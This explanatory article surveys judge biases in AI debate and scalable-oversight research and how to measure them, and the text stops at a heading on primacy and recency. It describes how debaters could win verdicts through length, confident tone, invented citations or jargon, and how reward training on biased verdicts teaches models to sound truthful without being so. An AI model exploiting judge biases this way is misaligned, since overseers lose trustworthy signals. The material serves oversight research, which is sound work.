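# Judge biases when humans and language models assess competing arguments

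## What is a judge bias, and why does it matter in a debate?

In research on artificial intelligence, a judge is the person or model that reads competing arguments and decides which answer is correct. A judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something irrelevant to which answer is correct, such as the order or length of the arguments. Both humans and large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show these biases, and the models are often used in place of people as judges. The biases matter most when the judge knows less than the debaters, because the judge then can't check the answer directly and has to rely mostly on the arguments.

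*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) prints the arguments that writers composed for two answers to a question about the main concern of an alien ship in a science-fiction story. One answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The other is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. The advocate for "masters" quotes the ship's machine, which begs the passengers not to hurt themselves because its masters will be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The advocate for "bounty hunters" quotes the same plea but argues that anyone who insists on undamaged captives is probably a bounty hunter. A rebuttal then calls the "masters" argument deceptive and cites a line about rabbits in a snare.

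Someone who has read the story can tell from memory that "masters" is correct, but a judge who has not read it must decide from the quotations and reasoning that both sides present.

### Debate, consultancy and what happens to the verdict

Debate here means a procedure in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, which may be wrong. The comparison comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which the consultant defends the correct answer half of the time. The judge may question the consultant but hears from no opponent. In the alien ship example, a judge in a consultancy might hear only the advocate for bounty hunters, and would have to work out alone what that advocate was leaving out.

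Verdicts matter beyond the question being debated because developers can train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second is predicted to score highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes the judgements instead of people. Debates can be used for training in the same way if the winning debater receives the reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. They expected human time to run short and suggested that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates.

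In each of these schemes, the learner is trained only on the judge's verdict, whether or not it is correct. Michael and colleagues point out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful even when they are not. They designed consultancy as a worst case of this problem. If a judge favours long arguments, training rewards length, and debaters may learn to exploit that preference.

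### Bias, noise and ignorance

The definition can be put a little more exactly. Let *e* be the evidence and reasoning in front of the judge, and *f* a feature irrelevant to correctness, for instance which answer the page lists first. Let P(*x* | *e*, *f*) be the probability that the judge picks answer *x*. The bias due to that feature is the difference

P(*x* | *e*, *f*) − P(*x* | *e*, *f′*),

where *f′* is the same feature after a change (the other answer now comes first) and *e* stays as it was. An unbiased judge has a difference of zero. Since experimenters can often change *f* on purpose while they leave *e* alone, the quantity is measurable.

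Random errors, such as a tired judge sometimes clicking the wrong button, differ from bias because they do not follow the feature. On questions that judges usually get right, these errors tend to cancel out when many people vote, but a bias that all the judges share does not. Voting can even make the result less accurate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority vote strengthens judgements that are slightly better than chance and degrades those that are slightly worse.

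Bias is different from lack of knowledge. If neither debater produces the passage that decides the question, the judge may well get it wrong, and would do so with the arguments in either order. More evidence fixes that kind of error. A biased judge can have all the evidence and still give a different verdict when someone swaps the labels. In practice the two problems probably reinforce each other, since a judge with little evidence to weigh has more room to rely on how the arguments look.

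### The premise, and where it rests on the judge

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries only to win. The researchers' hope that honesty will be the winning strategy depends on one claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

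"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports in advance, or hear every consideration for and against both places, as long as strong opponents narrow the debate to a statement the judge can assess.

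A theoretical argument gives this some support. In it, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that outputs true or false and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the question). On its own, H can settle only fairly easy questions. In a debate over a question *q*, Alice chooses a statement *x* and Bob chooses a reply *y*. Alice has a winning move when ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds, meaning some statement of hers survives every possible reply. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class is thought to be far larger than the class of problems H could solve alone.

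A debate about counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and so on until they disagree about a single number. H only has to add and subtract the counts, then check whether that number is prime.

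All of this depends on H getting the last step right. H tests whether a number is prime in the same way regardless of who spoke first or how confidently. If H is replaced by a judge who favours the longer statement, the debate still narrows to one point of dispute, but the liar can win that point by writing more.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they name several ways a human judge could make it fail. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Their rules also let a debater win by exposing one bad point among several, but a judge who has just seen Bob's weaker point exposed may still believe his more emotional one.

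The only full experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a machine as judge, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time. When two agents, one honest and one lying, committed to their labels in advance and took turns revealing pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but successful lies clustered on a few, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The paper attributes this mainly to a rule that kept the honest player from revealing blank pixels, so it is not strictly a judge bias, but it does show how an opponent who plays to win finds a weakness and keeps exploiting it.

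In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) were already asking whether human judges could be accurate when the debaters were better than they were at persuasion and deception. Irving and Askell wrote in 2019 that debate would make a strong judge more reliable but magnify a weak judge's biases, perhaps with a threshold of ability between the two. They called the threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on.

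They proposed to find out by using people in all three roles, since the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language. One of their suggestions shows what a test of bias looks like. An earlier field experiment had sent around 5,000 résumés to employers, varying only whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American, and the name changed the rate of replies. They suggested testing whether a few steps of debate about the résumé would shrink that gap. In their informal trials, ignorance also misled a judge. A layperson who had sat through an entire debate on computer science sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed.

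### The experiment with hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest side-by-side test of the idea on human and model judges. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, here science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The team kept only hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and gave the judge two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story.

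Each debate ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, and could see only the earlier rounds. A consultant, who had no opponent, got up to 300 words a round, so both kinds of transcript had a limit of 900 words. Debaters and consultants could quote the story using a tool that marked exact matches as verified, and the team told judges to trust only verified quotations. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo drafted sixteen versions of each argument and a preference model picked the most persuasive. In the final test, 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

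| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With two options, 48% accuracy is about what guessing would give. Debate raised the accuracy of both model and human judges by 28 percentage points compared with no help, and beat consultancy by 22 points for models and 10 for people. Model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive and less accurate when consultants were, as one would hope if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

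Khan and colleagues had found strong biases in their model judges, so they set the word limits and ran every model judgement twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. They therefore measured these accuracies, including the 76%, after limiting the effects of the judges' preferences for length and position.

Missing information seems to cause more of the remaining errors than bias does, at least among selected and motivated human judges. The team read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts, each of which could have several causes. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. Michael and colleagues, who tagged errors in a similar way, attributed 8%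 of the wrong verdicts in debates between people to rhetoric and style, but that is only two of about 25 verdicts. Someone reading a transcript can recognise that a judge was carried away by eloquence, but would be unlikely to notice that a judge favoured whichever answer came first, so this method may miss some biases.

### Earlier and later results

The first experiments of this kind found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), online workers had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw excerpts, and others saw excerpts plus one argument for each answer. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not. The arguments may have failed because neither side answered the other, so the follow-up study, the source of the alien ship, added rebuttals. Its judges were right 74.8% of the time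 with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues did not find this difference significant.

In both studies the judges could read the text themselves, for up to five minutes in the second. Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the text but let them ask questions over several rounds, and recruited members of a university debating team to argue. Their judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy against 80% in consultancy, largely because the model quoted little and lied unconvincingly. Khan and colleagues' debaters were the first models in this line of work to help human judges more than a lone consultant did.

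The gain from debate depends partly on whether the judge can see the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only model judges but tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with a judge answering unaided, debate did clearly better when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but helped little or not at all when both had the same material. Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is probably a weak comparison, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. So the 28-point gains on QuALITY do not show what debate adds in general, as they came partly from giving judges access to pieces of the story.

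Later work has studied judges who already have opinions on the topic, which the fictional stories had ruled out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 rated factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. This is somewhat reassuring about belief bias, but a judge who is right 70% of the time is still an unreliable source of rewards.

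The biases that matter most in these settings differ in which feature influences the verdict. The examples are invented and use the alien ship again.

| Bias | What moves the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The slot or label of an answer | The judge picks "masters" as answer A, and "bounty hunters" once that is answer A |
| Speaking-order effect | Who speaks first or last | The debater with the last word wins, whichever answer the page lists first |
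| Length bias | Length beyond what the content earns | Two sentences that repeat an earlier point turn a loss into a win |
| Confident tone | Certainty of expression | "Obviously bounty hunters" succeeds where "probably bounty hunters" failed, on the same quotation |
| Authority bias | Signs of expertise, whether or not they support the claim | A reference to a scholar who never wrote about the story wins the judge over |
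| Self-preference | The model judge's own authorship | A model favours the argument it wrote over an equally good one by somebody else |
| Belief bias | Agreement with what the judge already thinks | A judge who expects villains in space stories accepts the bounty hunters without weighing the quotations |

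## How can a bias be told apart from a correct preference?

A judge who picks the longer of two arguments in 65 debates out of 100 may have a length bias or may be judging well. A debater with the evidence on her side has more to quote and explain, so her argument will often be longer, and a judge who considers only the evidence could also pick the longer argument 65 times.

For model judges that score answers instead of picking a winner, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose average score doesn't change when an edit preserves an answer's facts and logic. Edits that fully preserve both are hard to find, and many studies have settled for weaker evidence.

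### Correlations and human verdicts

The easiest method is to collect verdicts on existing pairs of answers and correlate them with a surface feature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of model judges, measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A positive correlation shows that longer answers win more often, but it doesn't explain why they win.

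In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how far the correlational method can mislead. They tested it on a small model that only classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so they knew that length should hardly matter. They then selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive. The method still found an effect of length, which grew as they strengthened the link between length and positive reviews in the sample. They also examined several reward models, which RLHF trains to predict human judgements. The correlational estimates of these models' preference for length were much larger than the estimates from their own method, described below. They suggest that length bias in rewards may be "mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

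Comparing a judge with people who read the same pairs helps to separate bias from correct preference. If longer answers are often better, people should choose them often too, and only the judge's excess over the human rate suggests bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, which is about 15 points above an even split but only 4.7 points above the human rate of 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was close to zero when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long.

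Length bias would produce that pattern, but Mikhailov and colleagues warn that longer answers also differ in content, so the judges may have been reacting to the content instead. Researchers refine the comparison by adjusting for length in a regression. When the suspected bias is self-preference, they use other authors whose work is of matched quality as the baseline.

When a question has a known answer, judges can be scored against that answer instead of against human preference. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, making the correct answer longer in some pairs and shorter in others. A judge who simply prefers longer answers does well when the longer answer is correct and badly when it is wrong. Scoring by correctness suits debate, where the judge's task is to find the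 correct answer rather than the more pleasing one. However, the long and short answers differ in more than length.

### The swap test

Position is the easiest feature to isolate because an experimenter can change it without touching a word. In a swap test, the judge reads the same pair twice, with the positions exchanged. Neither answer has become any better in between, so if the winner changes, the cause is either position or chance. Two numbers describe the result:

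- Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Net slot preference is the share of pairs in which the first slot wins both times, minus the share in which the second slot wins both times.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, reported how often judges were consistent and how often they were biased towards each slot. The table shows two invented judges who each read 100 pairs in both orders.

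| | Same answer wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Consistency | Net slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 72 | 20 | 8 | 72% | +12 points |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0 |

Judge 2's choice of winner depended on which answer came first in 40 of the 100 pairs, compared with 28 for Judge 1, so its verdict in any single debate is less trustworthy. Judge 2 would still look unbiased in a study that reported only net preference, because it favors neither slot on average.

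Studies also report the net preference on another scale. *Reliability without Validity* uses |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the first slot. Judge 1 gives 200 verdicts. The 72 stable pairs contribute one first-slot verdict each and the 20 first-slot pairs contribute two each, for a total of 112, or 56%. The measure is therefore 0.06, half of the net preference of 0.12. Readers comparing papers need to check which measure each paper reports.

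Real judges can resemble Judge 2. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, had almost no net preference for either slot but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. The judges in that study could also declare a tie. Across all twelve, verdicts were consistent in 64.8% of cases, the first slot won in both orders in 15.0%, and the second slot won in both orders in 4.2%. In the remaining cases, the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

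Random error can lower consistency even when a judge has no position bias. Suppose a judge ignores position but departs from its usual verdict at random on 10% of readings. Two readings of the same pair would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a swap test would show 82% consistency. Random departures on about 28% of readings would be enough to produce Judge 2's results.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary when a model judges the same pair of answers repeatedly. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs fifty times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The answers were chosen to be similar in quality, which makes verdicts less stable. Their order was also randomised between runs, so the figure mixes noise with position effects. To separate the two, an experimenter has to repeat each order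 several times and check whether verdicts differ more between orders than within one. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists stability under repetition, consistency when the order is swapped, and fairness between the positions as separate measures.

Human judges remember a debate they have read, so experimenters usually have to show each order of the arguments to different people. This lets experimenters estimate a group's net preference, but not how consistent any one judge is.

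A perfect score on the swap test doesn't rule out other biases. A judge who always picks the longer argument is 100% consistent and has no slot preference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) lists order reversal and adding judges among the remedies that don't remove biases the judges share.

### Rewriting the argument

To test for length or tone, someone has to edit the text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs in which the content was meant to be equal, so that "tie" was the right verdict. In one set, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. He scored each judge by

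*b* = P(prefers the longer) − P(prefers the shorter).

A judge that prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs, prefers the shorter in 20%, and calls the rest ties has *b* = +0.40. The five judges' values of *b* ranged from +0.44 (Llama 3.3-70B) to −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4).

A tie may not be the right verdict, because an answer padded to nearly three times its length is arguably worse. The −0.12 may therefore reflect a correct preference for concision. As a control, Soumik included pairs in which one answer was a truncated copy of the other. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4 was not simply favouring short answers.

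He also compared the models' preference for markdown, the simple formatting that produces headings and bullet points, with that of human readers. On 30 pairs with the same content, four of the five models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. This makes it hard to explain the models' preference by readability alone, although two annotators and 30 pairs are a small sample.

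Most experimenters now use a language model to do the editing, and language models usually change more than they are told to. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors whatever else it had been asked to do. In one test, they studied whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter, and planted typing errors in the reviews that did. One such review received a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points.

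Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o changed the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also received a reward of −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is correct because both contain the same spelling correction. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The incidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effects must add to the reward without interacting with the feature under study. The first assumption would probably fail for some edits that matter in debates. A model asked to make an argument sound more confident may delete a caveat, and it can't be relied on to restore the same caveat when asked to reverse the change.

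### Manipulating each side in turn

Even an edit that changes only one thing is hard to interpret if it always favors the same side. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests whether model judges follow the crowd by adding a statement that most people prefer the worse of two answers. If accuracy falls, the judge may be following the supposed majority, or the extra sentence may just be distracting it. Saying instead that most people prefer the better answer would distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would rise if the judge follows the majority but not if it is distracted.

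The stronger design therefore applies the same manipulation to side A in some trials and to side B in others. The effect is half the difference in how often A wins:

effect = ½ [P(A wins | A manipulated) − P(A wins | B manipulated)].

The difference is halved because moving the manipulation from B to A both takes help away from B and gives it to A. Anything else that favours A, such as better evidence or an earlier slot, is present in both terms and largely cancels.

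*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used this design without editing the answers. In 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, it labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the new label and 42% when it carried the old one, an effect of 15 points (the paper reports the full gap of 30). With pairs of short stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 77% and 73% of the time under the two labellings. It clearly favoured the first story, because of either its position or its quality, but the label accounted for only 2 points. Neither model mentioned the labels in its written reasons in any condition, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the effect.

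In debates with known answers, the manipulated side can also be the correct side in some trials and the incorrect side in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with human judges and debates about detective stories. Side A won 66.9% of verdicts when its own speeches carried the manipulation and 49.7% when its opponent's did, an effect of 8.6 points. For the significance test they fitted the model

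log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins. *X* is +1 when A is manipulated, −1 when B is and 0 when neither is. The constant α absorbs whatever favours A in general, and a positive β means that judges move towards the manipulated side.

The single figure can hide an asymmetry. In the same experiment, A won 70.8% of verdicts when neither side's speeches were manipulated. Manipulating B's speeches lowered A's share by about 21 points, while manipulating A's speeches did not raise it. Only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so the asymmetry may be partly chance, but it could not have been detected without that baseline.

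Studies need to report accuracy separately from bias-following, the share of verdicts that go to the manipulated side. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time in ordinary debates. Adding jargon to the correct side raises this to 80%, and adding it to the incorrect side lowers it to 60%. If each side gets the jargon equally often, accuracy is still 70%, and the jargon seems harmless. But the side with the jargon won 80% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. That averages to 60%, compared with 50% if the jargon had no effect. Using these verdicts as rewards would teach debaters to use jargon. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which studies models that pass sentence in criminal cases, similarly separates bias from unequal inaccuracy. If the real sentence were 24 months for both a man and a woman, and the model gave him 26 and her 22, its errors would be equally large for both, but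 it would still be biased.

### Confidence as well as verdicts

A bias can change how sure a judge is without changing the verdict. A judge who is 75% confident in "bounty hunters" when that answer comes first, and 60% confident when it comes second, passes the swap test despite being affected by position. Studies that collect confidence can detect this. They can also check calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right in 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence.

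The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines confidence and accuracy in one number. If *pᵢ* is the judge's stated probability that verdict *i* is right, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it was right and 0 if not, the score over *N* verdicts is

(1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence and gets eight right. Each correct verdict contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If the judge had claimed certainty every time and still got eight right, the score would be 0.20. With only five right at 80% confidence, it would be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. A judge who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated if half of the verdicts are right, but is still useless, so calibration alone is not enough.

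Good overall calibration can also hide a bias. For example, a judge might always be 80% confident, but be right 90% of the time when siding with the shorter argument and 70% when siding with the longer. If the judge sides with each equally often, it looks perfectly calibrated unless someone splits the verdicts by length. The Brier score also requires probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale. Those ratings can be used to check whether more confident judges are right more often, which they were not in this study, but not whether a rating of 6 was too high.

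### Where the measurements can fail

Human verdicts are a poor standard for detecting a model's bias when people share it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their Hindi annotators favoured longer answers especially often, and that the model judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than the annotators did. Measured against the annotators, the judges would appear to have no length bias in Hindi even if they had a strong one.

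Rewriting can change content as well as style, even when the experimenters are careful. To make one side of a debate more verbose, Liu and colleagues gave it an additional supporting reason, so a judge who moved towards that side may have been responding to the reason. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tests for authority bias by inserting a plausible but meaningless academic citation into an answer. A judge who cannot look up the citation does not know that it is meaningless, and in ordinary life a claim with a source is somewhat more likely to be true. Date labels can also be informative. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o's preference for "new" text was stronger for factual questions than for stories, and a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. Such experiments show that a debater could win votes with a false citation or date, but they are weaker evidence that the judge is reasoning badly.

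Selection may have inflated the 8.6-point effect. Liu and colleagues first showed each manipulated debate to six language models, kept it if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The figure therefore describes manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a random sample of wordy or jargon-filled speeches would probably have a smaller effect. For debate as a training method, the selected figure may be the more relevant one, because training also favours arguments that win.

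The last problem arises when each item appears in only one order. In the same experiment, side A always spoke first, and it argued for the real culprit in two of the four stories and for an innocent suspect in the other two. This doesn't bias the estimate for the manipulations, because A speaks first in both halves of the formula. But testing whether judges are right more often when the side arguing for the real culprit speaks first means comparing two stories with two different ones, and the share of correct verdicts ranged from 29% in the hardest story to 72% in the easiest. With so few stories, a difference in difficulty could look like a speaking-order effect or hide one, and the only way to rule this out is to show every story in both orders.

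## Does the order of the arguments change the verdict?

Showing a debate "in both orders" can mean changing any of three things. In the alien ship debate, "masters" could be answer A or answer B. The judge could read the argument for "masters" before or after the argument for "bounty hunters". The advocate for "masters" could speak first, or speak second after seeing the opposing speech. Each can shift the verdict, and correcting for one may not correct for the others.

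| What changes | What stays the same | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The label or slot of an answer | Both arguments and the order of reading | Call "masters" B instead of A |
| The order of the finished arguments on the page | Every word of both arguments | Print the argument for "bounty hunters" first |
| Who speaks first or last | The question and the two answers | Hold the debate again with the speakers in the opposite order |

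Labels and printed order both produce position bias, while the order of speaking produces a speaking-order effect. Experiments often change more than one of these three at once. Khan and colleagues always printed Debater A's speech first in each round, so when they swapped the answers, each answer got a new letter and a new place on the page. If the verdict changed, either the letter or the place could have been the cause.

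### Labels, slots and the last word on debate.org

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) separated the effects for two OpenAI models from late 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used debates from debate.org, where one member argued for a motion (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and other members voted for the winner. Con spoke last in about 78% of these debates. Always picking the last speaker would have matched the voters' choice 68% of the time, so a model that favoured the last speaker would have looked fairly accurate.

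To rule this out, they drew a balanced sample of 1,300 debates. Pro spoke last in half of them, and in each half the voters had chosen Pro and Con equally often. After the transcript, they named the two candidates and asked which had won. They could change the order of the names, or the labels, without changing the speeches.

GPT-3.5 was biased towards the candidate named second in the instructions. With the labels A and B, naming the candidates in random order instead of always naming Pro first moved 86 verdicts from Con to Pro and only 25 from Pro to Con. GPT-3.5 was also biased towards certain labels. Labelling Pro as −1 and Con as 1, instead of the reverse, moved 556 verdicts from Con to Pro and 33 from Pro to Con.

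For the effect of the last word, the team kept Pro's name first throughout. The table gives GPT-3.5's verdicts.

| Labels (Pro / Con) | Pro spoke last | Con spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| A / B | 389 for Pro, 253 for Con | 215 for Pro, 427 for Con |
| P / C | 408 for Pro, 245 for Con | 184 for Pro, 460 for Con |
| 1 / −1 | 238 for Pro, 409 for Con | 70 for Pro, 575 for Con |
| Pro / Con | 399 for Pro, 218 for Con | 248 for Pro, 426 for Con |

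With the labels A and B, Pro won 61% of the verdicts when it spoke last and 33% when Con did. With the labels 1 and −1, Con won most of the verdicts even when Pro spoke last, because the preference for the label −1 was stronger than the preference for the last speaker and masked it.

GPT-4 showed the same biases based on the order of names and on who spoke last, but speaking last affected its verdicts less. With the labels A and B, Pro won 55% of GPT-4's verdicts when it spoke last and 45% when it didn't.

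The voters may also have been biased towards the last speaker, or last speakers may have deserved their wins because they could answer everything said before. Balancing the sample by the voters' choices removes any advantage the voters gave the last speaker, so the counts measure how much more the models favoured the last speaker than the voters did.

### Confident reversals

In the debates about hidden stories, Khan and colleagues found the largest position bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that wasn't trained to be an assistant, chose answer A every time. GPT-4-Turbo and the human judges were much less sensitive to position. The humans became more sensitive when they saw only the question and the two answers, without a debate, which fits the earlier suggestion that judges rely on irrelevant features when they have little evidence.

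The team measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. They expected confidence near 50% in debates where swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Average confidence was lower in these debates, but in 25% of cases (presumably of the reversals, though the wording is ambiguous) the model was over 98% confident despite reversing its verdict. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore not have removed these cases.

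### Position bias in 2026

Mikhailov and colleagues measured the effect in twelve more recent judges, the newest of which was GPT-5 (August 2025). Five models each answered 243 instructions, and the team paired the answers to each instruction in every possible way. Annotators and model judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

The position score counts +1 for a verdict in favour of the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. A judge who picks the same answer in both orders scores zero, because that answer wins once from each slot. The average score was +0.14, favouring the first slot, and overall consistency was 64.8%, but judges differed a great deal on both measures, as this selection shows.

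| Judge | Position score | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Verdict survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

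Even the most consistent judge changed about one verdict in eight when the order changed. Some of those changes are probably noise, since the team ran each order only once. On truthfulness, the criterion closest to a debate judge's task, 61.9% of verdicts stayed the same. But the judges were comparing answers to everyday requests, not arguments in a debate, and neither answer in a pair was written to refute the other.

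The annotators also favoured the first answer, in 58% to 64% of their untied judgements on every criterion except safety. But they saw each pair in only one order, so the better answers may have happened to come first more often.

*Reliability without Validity* covers newer models, on 2,391 pairs of chat answers. Its position measure, which must be roughly doubled to compare it with a position score, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Before testing the newest models, the researchers predicted that three judges built to reason before answering would stay below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, but GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same months as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.004, so a recent, capable judge may or may not have the bias.

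The bias also doesn't always favour the same slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on summaries of texts. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of these, and the first slot in both orders in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27, although it had favoured the first slot in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons. A correction estimated on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

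Order can also matter in debates with more than two arguments. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked models to rank all the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the results with a reference ranking, which a formula computed from a map of which arguments attack or support which. They then shuffled the arguments without altering the map. When Llama 3 70B's instructions included worked examples, its rank correlation with the reference fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on one set of debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The correlation did not fall in every setting, and shuffling also breaks up the conversation, so the model may have had trouble following the debate rather than favouring arguments in particular positions.

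### Primacy and recency in people

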